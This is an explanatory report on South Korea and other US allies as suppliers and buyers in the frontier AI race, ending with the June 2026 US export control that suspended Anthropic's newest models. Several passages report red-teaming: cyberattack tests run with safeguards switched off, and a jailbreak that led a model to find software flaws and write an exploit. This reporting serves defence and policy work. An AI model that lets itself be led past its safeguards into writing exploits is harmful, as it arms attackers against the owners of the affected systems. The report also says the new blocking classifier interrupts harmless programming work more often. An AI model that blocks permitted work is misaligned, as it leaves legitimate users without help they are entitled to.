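# South Korea and Other US Allies in the Frontier AI Race Between American Firms: Opportunities and Risks

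## What is the race between American firms, and where does South Korea stand in it?

A handful of American companies make most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) lead the field, with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI a little behind. The phrase "AI race" refers both to these companies' competition for customers and technical prestige and to the competition between the United States and China.

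South Korea takes part in the race mainly as a supplier and a customer. Its factories make most of the specialised memory that sits beside advanced AI chips, and its companies and ministries buy access to the models that run on those chips. It also trains its own models, which trail the best American ones. Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and other American allies are in similar positions, with different strengths.

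### Who leads, and by how much

The lead changes quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine evaluations of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into one score. When it released a new version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50. Two weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60. Within a week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it, according to PYMNTS' *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 scores 65 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took second place with 62, five points above its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence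 Index* (2026).

Five points separate the three leading firms on the index, but Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks them differently. Its general ranking for 23–29 November had three Gemini models at the top, Meta's Muse Wonder level with the third of them, and no OpenAI model in the first ten, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Arena's votes measure which answers people like, while the index measures whether a model finishes difficult work. For a buyer, the three firms' models are near-substitutes, and a gap that looks large one month can close the next, partly because new models come out so often. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 large models between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year to 18 November, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

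Chinese developers trail American ones by a margin that depends heavily on the test. The best Chinese model in the October index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, which was 12 points behind the leader at the time and is 19 behind Fable 5.2. Under the previous version of the index, the gap was 3 points. Between the two versions, Artificial Analysis moved most of the index to private questions, which developers cannot train on, and added scientific research tasks, on which Kimi scored 34% and the best American model 63%. Either change could account for the wider gap. The gap is very small on Arena, where the top Chinese model ranked 22nd, but its rating implies that voters would choose it over first-placed Gemini about 44 times in 100.

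Cybersecurity tests point to a larger gap. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results of tests that British and American government testing bodies ran in July on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see less of their ability. Taken together, these results suggest that a Korean office could replace an American model with a Chinese one for routine writing with little loss, but that a security team or research laboratory could not.

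Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which appeared on 16 November, may have narrowed the gap with American models in programming. Alibaba says the model beats Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, The Straits Times reported in *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, and Arena's separate website-building ranking put it ninth, just behind OpenAI's newest models.

Everyone else is further back, in large part because of money. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, according to *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings. The paper also cites a South Korean ministry's tally of "notable" models in 2025, based on a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. The tally includes 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean models. Eight is a lot for a country of South Korea's size,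 but the tally gives little indication of how good each model is.

### What a customer abroad buys

Suppose that a bank in Seoul wants an American model to read loan applications and draft a summary of each for its credit officers. (The bank is invented; the prices are real.)

The developer trained the model long before the bank signed up. It ran enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers a little at a time until the network predicted the data well, and then trained the network further to follow instructions. The finished numbers are called the model's weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its developer. Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. Training takes a vast amount of computing power, or compute. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China together control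 about 90% of the compute used to build and run frontier systems.

Each time a credit officer submits an application, the model runs on it. This is called inference, and it uses compute. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 10,000-token application with a 1,000-token summary would cost the bank about three cents on that model and about twelve cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Any intermediate reasoning the model writes adds to the bill.

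The bank sends the application over the internet to computers that the developer or an American cloud company controls, and gets the summary back without ever receiving the model's weights. This is called hosted access, and every flagship that the three leading American firms released in November works this way. The developer can therefore change what the bank pays and what it gets. Google, for instance, set Gemini 4 Carbon's price to double at the end of November. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks, because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. The developer can also end the service, by choice or on a government's order.

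An open-weight model would give the bank more control. Its developer publishes the weights, the bank copies them onto its own machines, and nobody can take the copy back. The customer's data can also stay in the building. But open-weight models are less capable. The best of them scored 32 on the October index, below even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. Chinese firms have been the main source of strong open-weight models, but Alibaba did not publish Qwen4-Max's weights and promised to make smaller versions available.

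### Where South Korea sits in the supply chain

An AI model is the end product of a long industrial chain. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a government-funded research body, asked 38 specialists to rate South Korea's dependence on foreign suppliers at each stage on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column of the table gives the score for each stage where Seulgi Son reported one for the news site DigitalToday.

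| Layer | Who supplies South Korea | What South Korea supplies to others | Foreign dependence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (Netherlands), Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Some specialised machines, such as Hanmi Semiconductor's equipment for stacking memory | – |
| Memory | Chiefly its own Samsung and SK Hynix | High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside AI chips, and ordinary memory for servers and phones | – |
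| AI chips | Nvidia (US) for design, TSMC (Taiwan) for manufacture and packaging | Samsung's contract manufacturing; small volumes of inference chips from start-ups such as Rebellions | 4.93 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, beside the domestic firms Naver and KT | Little; domestic providers serve mostly the home market | 4.33 |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Chinese developers for open weights | A small number of its own models | 4.00 |
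| Applications | American office and programming software, beside Korean services such as Naver's and Kakao's | Software inside exported phones, cars and machinery | 2.88 |

The survey is a small sample of opinion, and 21 of the 38 respondents specialise in models. Its scores for the risk of losing supply suggest that a country can depend almost wholly on a foreign product and still be fairly safe if the supplier cannot take it back. The specialists rated dependence on foreign development platforms at 4.81, almost as high as for AI chips, because programmers everywhere build on PyTorch, a toolkit that came from Meta. Yet they rated the supply risk for these platforms at only 2.63, because PyTorch is open source and anyone may copy it and keep using it. The risk score was 4.15 for AI chips, 3.50 for cloud and 3.36 for models.

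KISDI concluded that South Korea cannot become self-reliant across the whole chain in the short term. Son quotes an industry official who said that in hardware the country is competitive on its own only in DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM.

Some Korean strategists value the same position more highly. Sung-han Kim, South Korea's national security adviser in 2022–23, argues in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, that countries win by spreading AI through factories, power grids and armies, and that inventing the best model is only part of winning. Because the United States has lost much of its manufacturing, he says, it needs a partner that can build memory, batteries, robots and nuclear power stations. He calls America the brain of the AI revolution and Korea much of its body. His argument is strongest for memory, where American chip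 designers have few other suppliers. China is already formidable in robotics and industrial automation, as Brookings points out, and Korean firms in those markets have to compete with cheaper machines.

### What an AI middle power is

"Middle power" is an old and disputed term in international relations. Writers on AI have used it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies deploy and sell frontier models, through the size of its market, its influence on neighbours or the rules it writes. Because this definition doesn't depend on wealth, it includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers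 in the study. The other eighteen jurisdictions are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

Schwab and colleagues count a country as a middle power if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 30 July 2026. They take this threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that uses it to define frontier models. Britain counts as a middle power even though Google DeepMind is based in London, presumably because Google is headquartered in California.

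France and Canada are borderline cases. Each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto, but both companies fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations on estimated compute. A single large training run could put either company above it. That would change France's legal position more than its commercial one. Paris could then regulate a frontier developer at home, as Washington can, but Mistral would still be trying to catch up with rivals whose costs, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, rise two to three and a half times a year. The choice of threshold also matters, since the EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure.

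South Korea has a larger AI industry than most of the other countries on the list, but it shares their basic problem. Schwab and colleagues describe that problem as governing models from companies that the country can neither license nor tax.

### Weaponized interdependence

The usual term for this kind of exposure is "weaponized interdependence", which political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in a 2019 article to describe how states use their control over network hubs. Networks that carry money and information tend to grow around a few hubs, since a newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use it, can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). This account differs from an older view of trade, which held that mutual dependence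 restrains governments because both sides lose from a break.

One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Hosted models have the same structure, in which the invented bank in Seoul and thousands of other customers send their work to a few companies under American law. Washington showed the chokepoint effect in June 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone, allies included. Hosting makes the effect unusually fast because a hosted model stops when the developer closes the connection, whereas Nvidia chips already in a Korean data centre keep working after an export ban.

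The evidence on surveillance is less direct. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it linked to the Chinese state using its coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, so a developer can evidently see much of what its customers do. American law also allows the authorities to demand data that American providers store abroad. An ally would find it hard to discover whether anyone had used these powers to read its AI traffic.

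SWIFT has no rival of similar size, but allies hoping to gain from the AI race can choose among several American firms that sell frontier models and undercut one another. If Anthropic raises its prices or releases a poor model, the bank can move to OpenAI or Google. But Washington could order all three firms to cut off access at once, and the bank would then have to fall back on Chinese models, Korean models or whatever weights it had already downloaded.

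## What does an ally gain when American firms compete for its business?

In ordinary times, the hypothetical bank in Seoul benefits from the race because three firms sell similar products and each wants the bank's contract. South Korea is also a valuable market. It accounts for 1.5% of ChatGPT's downloads but 5.4% of the app's revenue, second only to the United States, according to Sensor Tower figures in 세계일보's *한국 AI 구독 2년새 400% 급증…10명 중 7명 '2030'*.

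### Cheaper models and the freedom to switch

Competition holds prices down because customers can leave. Early in 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a plan with advertising, at 15,000 won (about $10) a month. Google followed with AI Plus at 11,000 won, well under half the 29,000 won it charged for AI Pro, according to 노 in *1년 간 480억시간 흡수한 생성형 AI…"되는 사업" 판단에 수익 경쟁 본격화*. AI Plus is cheaper partly because it has lower usage limits and less storage than AI Pro, but it gives people more use of Google's better models than the free version does.

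Companies save mostly by matching the model to the job. If GPT-6.2 Sol's loan summaries are good enough for a bank, Anthropic will struggle to charge four times as much for the same work on Claude Fable 5.2. Prices don't always fall, though. Google plans to raise the price of Gemini 4 Carbon.

Buyers also benefit when the firms often overtake one another. A bank that can switch suppliers gets whichever model is ahead, and one that can't still gains because its supplier has to respond to a rival's release or lose other customers.

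### What Koreans use and pay for

About six in ten South Korean smartphone users, or 30.75 million people, opened a generative AI app in September 2026, according to estimates by the market researcher WiseApp reported in ZDNet Korea's *생성형 AI 앱 순위 공개* (2026). That was 19% more than a year earlier, and the time they spent rose by 64%. ChatGPT had 24.7 million monthly users, Gemini 9.87 million and Claude 4.04 million. The most popular Korean app, SK Telecom's A., had 1.1 million. The estimates come from a panel of phone users, so they exclude anyone who uses AI only on an office computer.

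Spending follows a different pattern. In December 2025, ChatGPT took 71.5% of Korean payments for seven AI services and Claude took 10.7%, according to The Decoder's *South Koreans now spend more on AI subscriptions than Netflix each month*. Two months later, card spending on the main AI services reached a record 90.55 billion won ($60.6 million), and Claude's share was 30%, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI Korea pushes back on report claiming Claude surge*. Claude had only 770,000 monthly users on phones at the time, but companies made most of its card payments, and its average transaction was about double the industry average. By November 2026, Claude was well ahead of ChatGPT in Korean card payments, according to 이데일리's *클로드, 국내 결제액 챗GPT 추월…유료 AI 시장 판도 변화* (2026).

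Kim Kyoung-hoon, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, disputed the February comparison. He said large clients often pay by invoice, so a company that upgrades to ChatGPT Enterprise disappears from the card data. He has a point, since Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, began reselling ChatGPT Enterprise in December 2025 and had signed more than ten clients by the following spring. But card data would also miss Anthropic's invoiced contracts, so they can't show which firm earns more in South Korea. They do show that a supplier can lose its lead among card payers within a year.

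### The American firms in Seoul

OpenAI opened its Korean office in September 2025 and published an "economic blueprint" for the country, *AI in South Korea* (2025), the next month. The blueprint recommends a "dual-track strategy", in which South Korea keeps developing its own models while its businesses adopt frontier models from abroad. Partnerships would stay out of areas integral to national security and begin with paperwork for small firms, note-taking and administration in hospitals, and lesson preparation and basic tutoring in schools.

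The blueprint is also a sales document. It recommends government incentives for small firms to adopt generative AI and encourages local authorities to sign agreements with frontier developers such as OpenAI. It cites a Bank of Korea projection that AI could add as much as 12.6% to GDP, but that figure is an upper limit for AI in general and is little help in estimating the value of any one supplier. Its claim that Korean developers would learn from foreign partners rests largely on plans, including data centres that OpenAI, Samsung and SK had only agreed to explore.

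The commercial results are easier to see. Besides the Samsung SDS contracts, OpenAI announced partnerships in December 2026 with eight Korean services, including the cosmetics chain Olive Young, the fashion site Musinsa and the online grocer Kurly, to let its users reach these services through OpenAI products.

Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June 2026, five days after Washington restricted foreign access to its most advanced models. *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026) reports that executives refused to discuss the restrictions at the press conference. Under a Korean director who had held senior posts at Google Cloud and Microsoft Korea, the company offered to work with a research consortium of leading Korean universities and hold events for local developers.

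Large Korean companies were already customers. Naver, which develops its own AI models, had given Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to its entire engineering unit. The games company Nexon was also using it, LG CNS was supplying Claude to its developers, and Samsung SDS was introducing Anthropic's tools at Samsung Electronics. These companies gain early use of the best tools, even where a Korean alternative exists. However, they have announced only that they are adopting the tools, not that output has measurably improved. The Seoul office also explains little of Claude's growth, since Claude's card revenue in February was already nine times that of a year earlier.

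A local presence also helps American firms lobby. The American Chamber of Commerce in Korea set up an AI Leadership Council in July to bring executives' views to Korean policymakers, according to The Korea Times' *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation*.

### Should an ally import what it cannot build?

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should focus on buying frontier AI. Leicht, who also co-wrote a plan for the United States to promote AI exports to its allies, warns that if these countries settle for weaker AI, their firms would lose business to foreign rivals, their ministries would struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and attackers using stolen or openly published models could overwhelm their defences.

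He argues that middle powers can't make the best models themselves. They have less capital, energy, talent and access to chips than the United States and China, and they lack the sales that help the leaders pay for their next models. He doubts that a new technique would let them avoid the spending, because finding one and making it useful both take a lot of compute.

Leicht warns most sharply against national champions that are fairly good. Such projects fail slowly, and a government that has spent a few hundred million on one will be tempted to wait another year instead of admitting a mistake. It may also push offices and companies to use an inferior product to keep the project going. Leicht would have governments give domestic developers limited support and negotiate national agreements with several foreign developers. He thinks ordinary subscriptions are not secure enough because the seller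 can change the terms at any time.

The agreements would have to deal with dangers of very different severity:

- **Higher prices or a weaker product.** The buyer protects itself by building software that can run on rival firms' models.
- **Rationing.** A developer short of compute may put its own training runs or its domestic customers first. A country can't stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil, so it needs contracts for inference in several places and some capacity at home.
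- **A complete cut-off.** Leicht regards this as a remote possibility, because it would ruin the exporter's reputation. He would still keep secure domestic systems for national security and a second-tier developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback that allies share.

The best reply is that imports may be less secure than he supposes. Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Japanese company Sakana AI, wrote *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026) soon after the June restrictions. Ito agrees that most countries shouldn't try to build a rival to ChatGPT, but says no country can now assume uninterrupted access to someone else's system. He wants governments to be able to test models for themselves and switch between them.

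The US government can override an ally's agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI by imposing an export control. The closest example Leicht gives of the deal he wants is the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal, which he concedes has stalled. American models have their clearest advantage in cybersecurity and scientific research, and Washington intervened in June over cybersecurity. Leicht's case for importing is therefore strongest for some of the uses where supply is least dependable. That is a reason for South Korea to spend more on the fallback than his account of a remote danger would suggest, though I don't think it's a reason to stop buying.

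### What a second and third supplier are worth

Ito also argues that using several models deters coercion, because blocking one achieves little when customers can move to another. To see how far that holds, suppose that each American firm has a 5% chance in any year of failing the bank, through a long outage, a dispute or a price the bank can't pay, and that one firm's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that Washington orders all American firms to stop serving South Korea.

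The bank loses all its American models if the order comes or if every supplier fails. If the order has probability *q* and each of *n* suppliers fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of losing them all is q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

| American suppliers | Chance of having none, if no order is possible | Chance of having none, with a 2% chance of an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% |
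| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.0% |

The second supplier provides nearly all of the reduction in risk, and no number of extra American suppliers can push the risk below 2%. Competition protects the bank against one firm's failure, but not against an order from Washington that covers every American firm. Ito's argument therefore holds only for an order that covers a single firm, which the bank can treat as one more way for a supplier to fail.

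A fallback outside Washington's reach would help far more than a fourth American contract. If the bank kept an open-weight model on its own machines, with a 10% chance of it being unusable when needed, the chance of having no working model would drop to about 0.2%. The bank would have to use a weaker model in the meantime. The example also understates the risk that the American firms could fail together, since they rely on many of the same chips and cloud companies.

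### Lock-in and the money that goes abroad

The sums above assume that the bank can change supplier at once. In practice its staff will have written instructions that suit one model, connected that model to the loan files and learned where it makes mistakes. They would have to repeat much of that work with another model. Naver would face the same problem across a whole engineering unit.

Korean consumers seem less tied to a single provider. 박 reports in *AI 앱에 지갑연다”…생성형AI 인앱 구매 수익 2700억원 돌파, 450%↑폭증* that the share of paying ChatGPT users who also pay for another AI service rose from 23.2% to 40.8% in a year. KB Kookmin Card found a much lower figure among its own customers, only 6.5% of whom subscribed to two or more AI products during 2025, according to 세계일보. KB can't see what people pay for with other companies' cards, which may explain some of the gap. For companies, switching can be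 easier through a middleman such as Samsung SDS, which already sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products.

Most of the money that Koreans spend on these services goes abroad. South Korea ran a record deficit of $2.84 billion in computer and mobile software copyright in the first half of 2026, up from $2.31 billion in the previous six months, *해외 AI·OTT 사용 늘자⋯지식서비스 무역 8.9조 적자* (홍, 2026) reports. That category includes AI subscriptions, games and the industrial software that runs chipmaking equipment. A Bank of Korea official said that the AI sums were still small but growing very fast. At February's rate, card payments for AI would total about $360 million over six months, excluding invoiced payments. The bank can't give a precise figure, and its governor, Shin Hyun-song, acknowledged in October that it has trouble separating out AI subscriptions and promised better statistics, according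 to *신현송 “AI 구독료 집계 한계 개선해야* (유, 2026).

Some money comes back to Korea, because Google pays Samsung to carry the Gemini app on its phones, as a Bank of Korea official explained in 김, in *챗GPT· 넷플릭스 구독료 늘자…지식서비스 무역적자 15조, 12년 만 최대최대*. He also compared imported knowledge services to raw materials that Korean companies turn into more valuable exports. On that view, a growing AI bill is a problem only if the companies paying it don't become more productive.

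### Who may book a train

American firms also need access to South Korean websites. An AI agent, a program that books, buys and makes calls for its user, is of little use if those sites block it. In late 2026, this led to a public dispute over train tickets.

KORAIL, the state rail operator, blocked an agent called Pickle from its booking system. OpenAI's agent, Dot, can't book KTX high-speed trains either. KORAIL then agreed to open the system to three groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Times' *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns*. The three groups belong to the government's "AI for all" project, which is due to launch in mid-December and will offer free, unlimited agents that run on Korean models. The government is supplying computing power equal to 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to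 debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026).

KORAIL says it treats domestic and foreign services alike. Its partners will connect through an official application programming interface (API), a gateway built for outside software, with clear rules on security and responsibility. Pickle, by contrast, logs in with a customer's account and operates the website as a person would. KORAIL already objected to automated booking before the dispute. It introduced a detection system in July 2025 to stop ticket hoarding, and had blocked 17 million abnormal connections by August 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *KTX 매크로 잘 썼는데 막혔네” 대통령 직속 AI위원 논란…해명은?*.

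That defence explains why KORAIL blocked Pickle, but not who can get the official connection. Start-ups fear that the government will reserve it for its partners. American firms could call the arrangement a trade barrier, as Washington did with South Korea's limits on exporting detailed map data. Google first asked for that data in 2007 and won conditional approval only in February 2026. So far the complaint is partly hypothetical, because the industry officials quoted by The Korea Times were discussing what Seoul would do if Meta, Google or OpenAI asked for the same access.

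This is also not a simple contest between Korean and foreign firms. Pickle is a Silicon Valley company with Korean founders, and Korean users downloaded its app more than 540,000 times in November, according to The Korea Times' *Controversy surrounding AI agents grows, as S. Korean companies restrict Pickle app* (2026). The Korea Times' *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping* (2026) reports that Naver has barred Pickle from signing in for users but still lets them shop through OpenAI's agent. It also reports that the retailer Coupang now requires agents to have written approval or use a method it permits. Both companies earn money from advertising that agents skip. Smaller shops such as Gmarket and SSG.com admit agents because they may bring new customers. Musinsa announced restrictions on automated services in the same week that OpenAI named it as a partner.

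A large American firm with staff in Seoul can negotiate access to KORAIL's API more easily than a start-up can. If ministries also reserve public services for their chosen partners, Korean users will lose some of the choice that the race gives them, and the government will be protecting domestic products in the way Leicht warns against. KORAIL could avoid most of these problems by publishing its security requirements and opening the API to any agent that meets them.

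## How did South Korea lose access to Anthropic's models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the version on general sale, came back on 1 July. Anthropic's older models kept running.

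*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order was a milder version of the one that could cut off the bank in Seoul however many American suppliers it used.

### How Korean organisations got Mythos

Anthropic announced an early version of Mythos in April. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, so the company kept it off general sale. It set up Project Glasswing to give vetted organisations early access so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

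Seoul was keen to join the project. On 11 May, officials from the Ministry of Science and ICT, the foreign ministry, the intelligence service, financial regulators and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) met Anthropic's head of global policy. According to Digital Today's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos*, the outcome was uncertain because the White House opposed expanding the project.

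Anthropic expanded it anyway on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in at least 15 countries. The next day the ministry confirmed that KISA was among them, The Straits Times reported in *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and the mobile carrier SK Telecom also joined.

Within days, the White House asked Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic complied at once, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026). American officials suspected SK Telecom of links to China. The carrier earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The article traces the concern to SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests in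 semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom itself owned about 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. SK Telecom denied ties to China and said the anonymous claims in the foreign press "lack verified facts".

The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. SK Hynix belongs to the same group, yet Tom's Hardware mentions no demand to remove it. SK Telecom's $100 million investment in Anthropic in 2023 evidently did not protect it. Washington got SK Telecom removed with a request rather than a legal order, so the company had no licence to apply for and no decision to appeal.

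### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with the later 5.2 versions, the two differed only in their safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to Glasswing members. (One law firm's account, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), places the release of Mythos 5 in April, apparently confusing it with the earlier version.)

The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time (6:21 on Saturday morning in Seoul), according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer says the department allowed 90 minutes for compliance. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Even parts of the US National Security Agency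 lost access to Mythos 5, GovConWire reported.

For most Korean customers, the immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and firms could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. Companies whose software automatically uses the newest Claude model faced a greater risk. If the bank in Seoul had set up its loan program that way, the summaries could have stopped until someone switched the program to another model.

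KISA, Samsung and SK Hynix lost more. They had joined Glasswing to find weaknesses in their own systems, and the order shut them out barely ten days later.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", meaning American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, so a Korean engineer at an American power company on the list could use Mythos 5. It did not cover KISA, the security agency of an allied government.

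Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It is less clear when Korean organisations regained Mythos. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still working with the government to extend access to its international Glasswing partners. An update of 1 July says that access to both models "is now restored" but does not mention the Korean members.

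| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 for ordinary Korean customers | Mythos for Korean Glasswing members | Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–8 June | Not yet released | Yes, in its earlier version; SK Telecom removed within days | Not yet released |
| 9–12 June | Yes | Yes, except SK Telecom | Yes |
| 12–26 June | No | No | No |
| 26–30 June | No | No | Yes |
| From 1 July | Yes | Anthropic announced a general return but gave no date for Korean members | Yes |

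The end of the export controls removed the legal barrier for everyone, but the White House had excluded SK Telecom before the controls began.

### Why Washington acted

Commerce's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The source was Amazon, which has invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, sells Claude through its cloud service, and offers competing models of its own. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

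Amazon CEO Andy Jassy took the finding to senior officials the day before the order, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Fortune could not establish whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It ran the same tests on weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Tom's Hardware reported that about 100 security specialists signed an open letter making a similar point about the whole class of models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claims are specific enough for others to check, and the government published no comparable evidence.

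The Korean carrier may also have mattered. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises a Washington Post account that the administration started considering export controls when Anthropic took several days to hand over the names of the new Glasswing members, and then found the carrier on the list. The news site Semafor gave another reason, that a China-linked group had gained access to the model.

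These accounts fit together reasonably well. The argument over Glasswing would explain why officials already had export controls in mind, and Amazon's report would explain why they acted on 12 June. Anthropic's steps to end the dispute also suggest that the jailbreak was the immediate cause. It trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and this blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and more staff and computing power for joint testing.

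Fable 5 therefore came back slightly changed. Anthropic says the new classifier interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. That would make it easier to obey another such order without cutting off Americans. Foreign customers would then be more exposed than in June, when American companies and agencies also lost the models and had every reason to want them back.

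### How a running model became an export

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the regulations the Commerce Department enforces under it, cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This is why the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in America.

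The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally publishes a rule listing what needs a licence. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, telling it that particular exports now require one, without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. BIS has sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. Anthropic could have applied for licences, so its letter did not formally ban foreign use, but the company could hardly have applied for every foreign customer of a mass-market product in 90 minutes.

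Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the two legal grounds in the letter. The 2018 act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The regulations let BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

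The firm doubts that either ground covers hosted access, because the bank in Seoul neither receives the model's weights nor learns how to build it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. The letter, however, treated such use as a release of controlled technology.

Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

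It is also unclear exactly what the department was controlling. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, covered model weights, while the June letter covered the models themselves. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not name that item.

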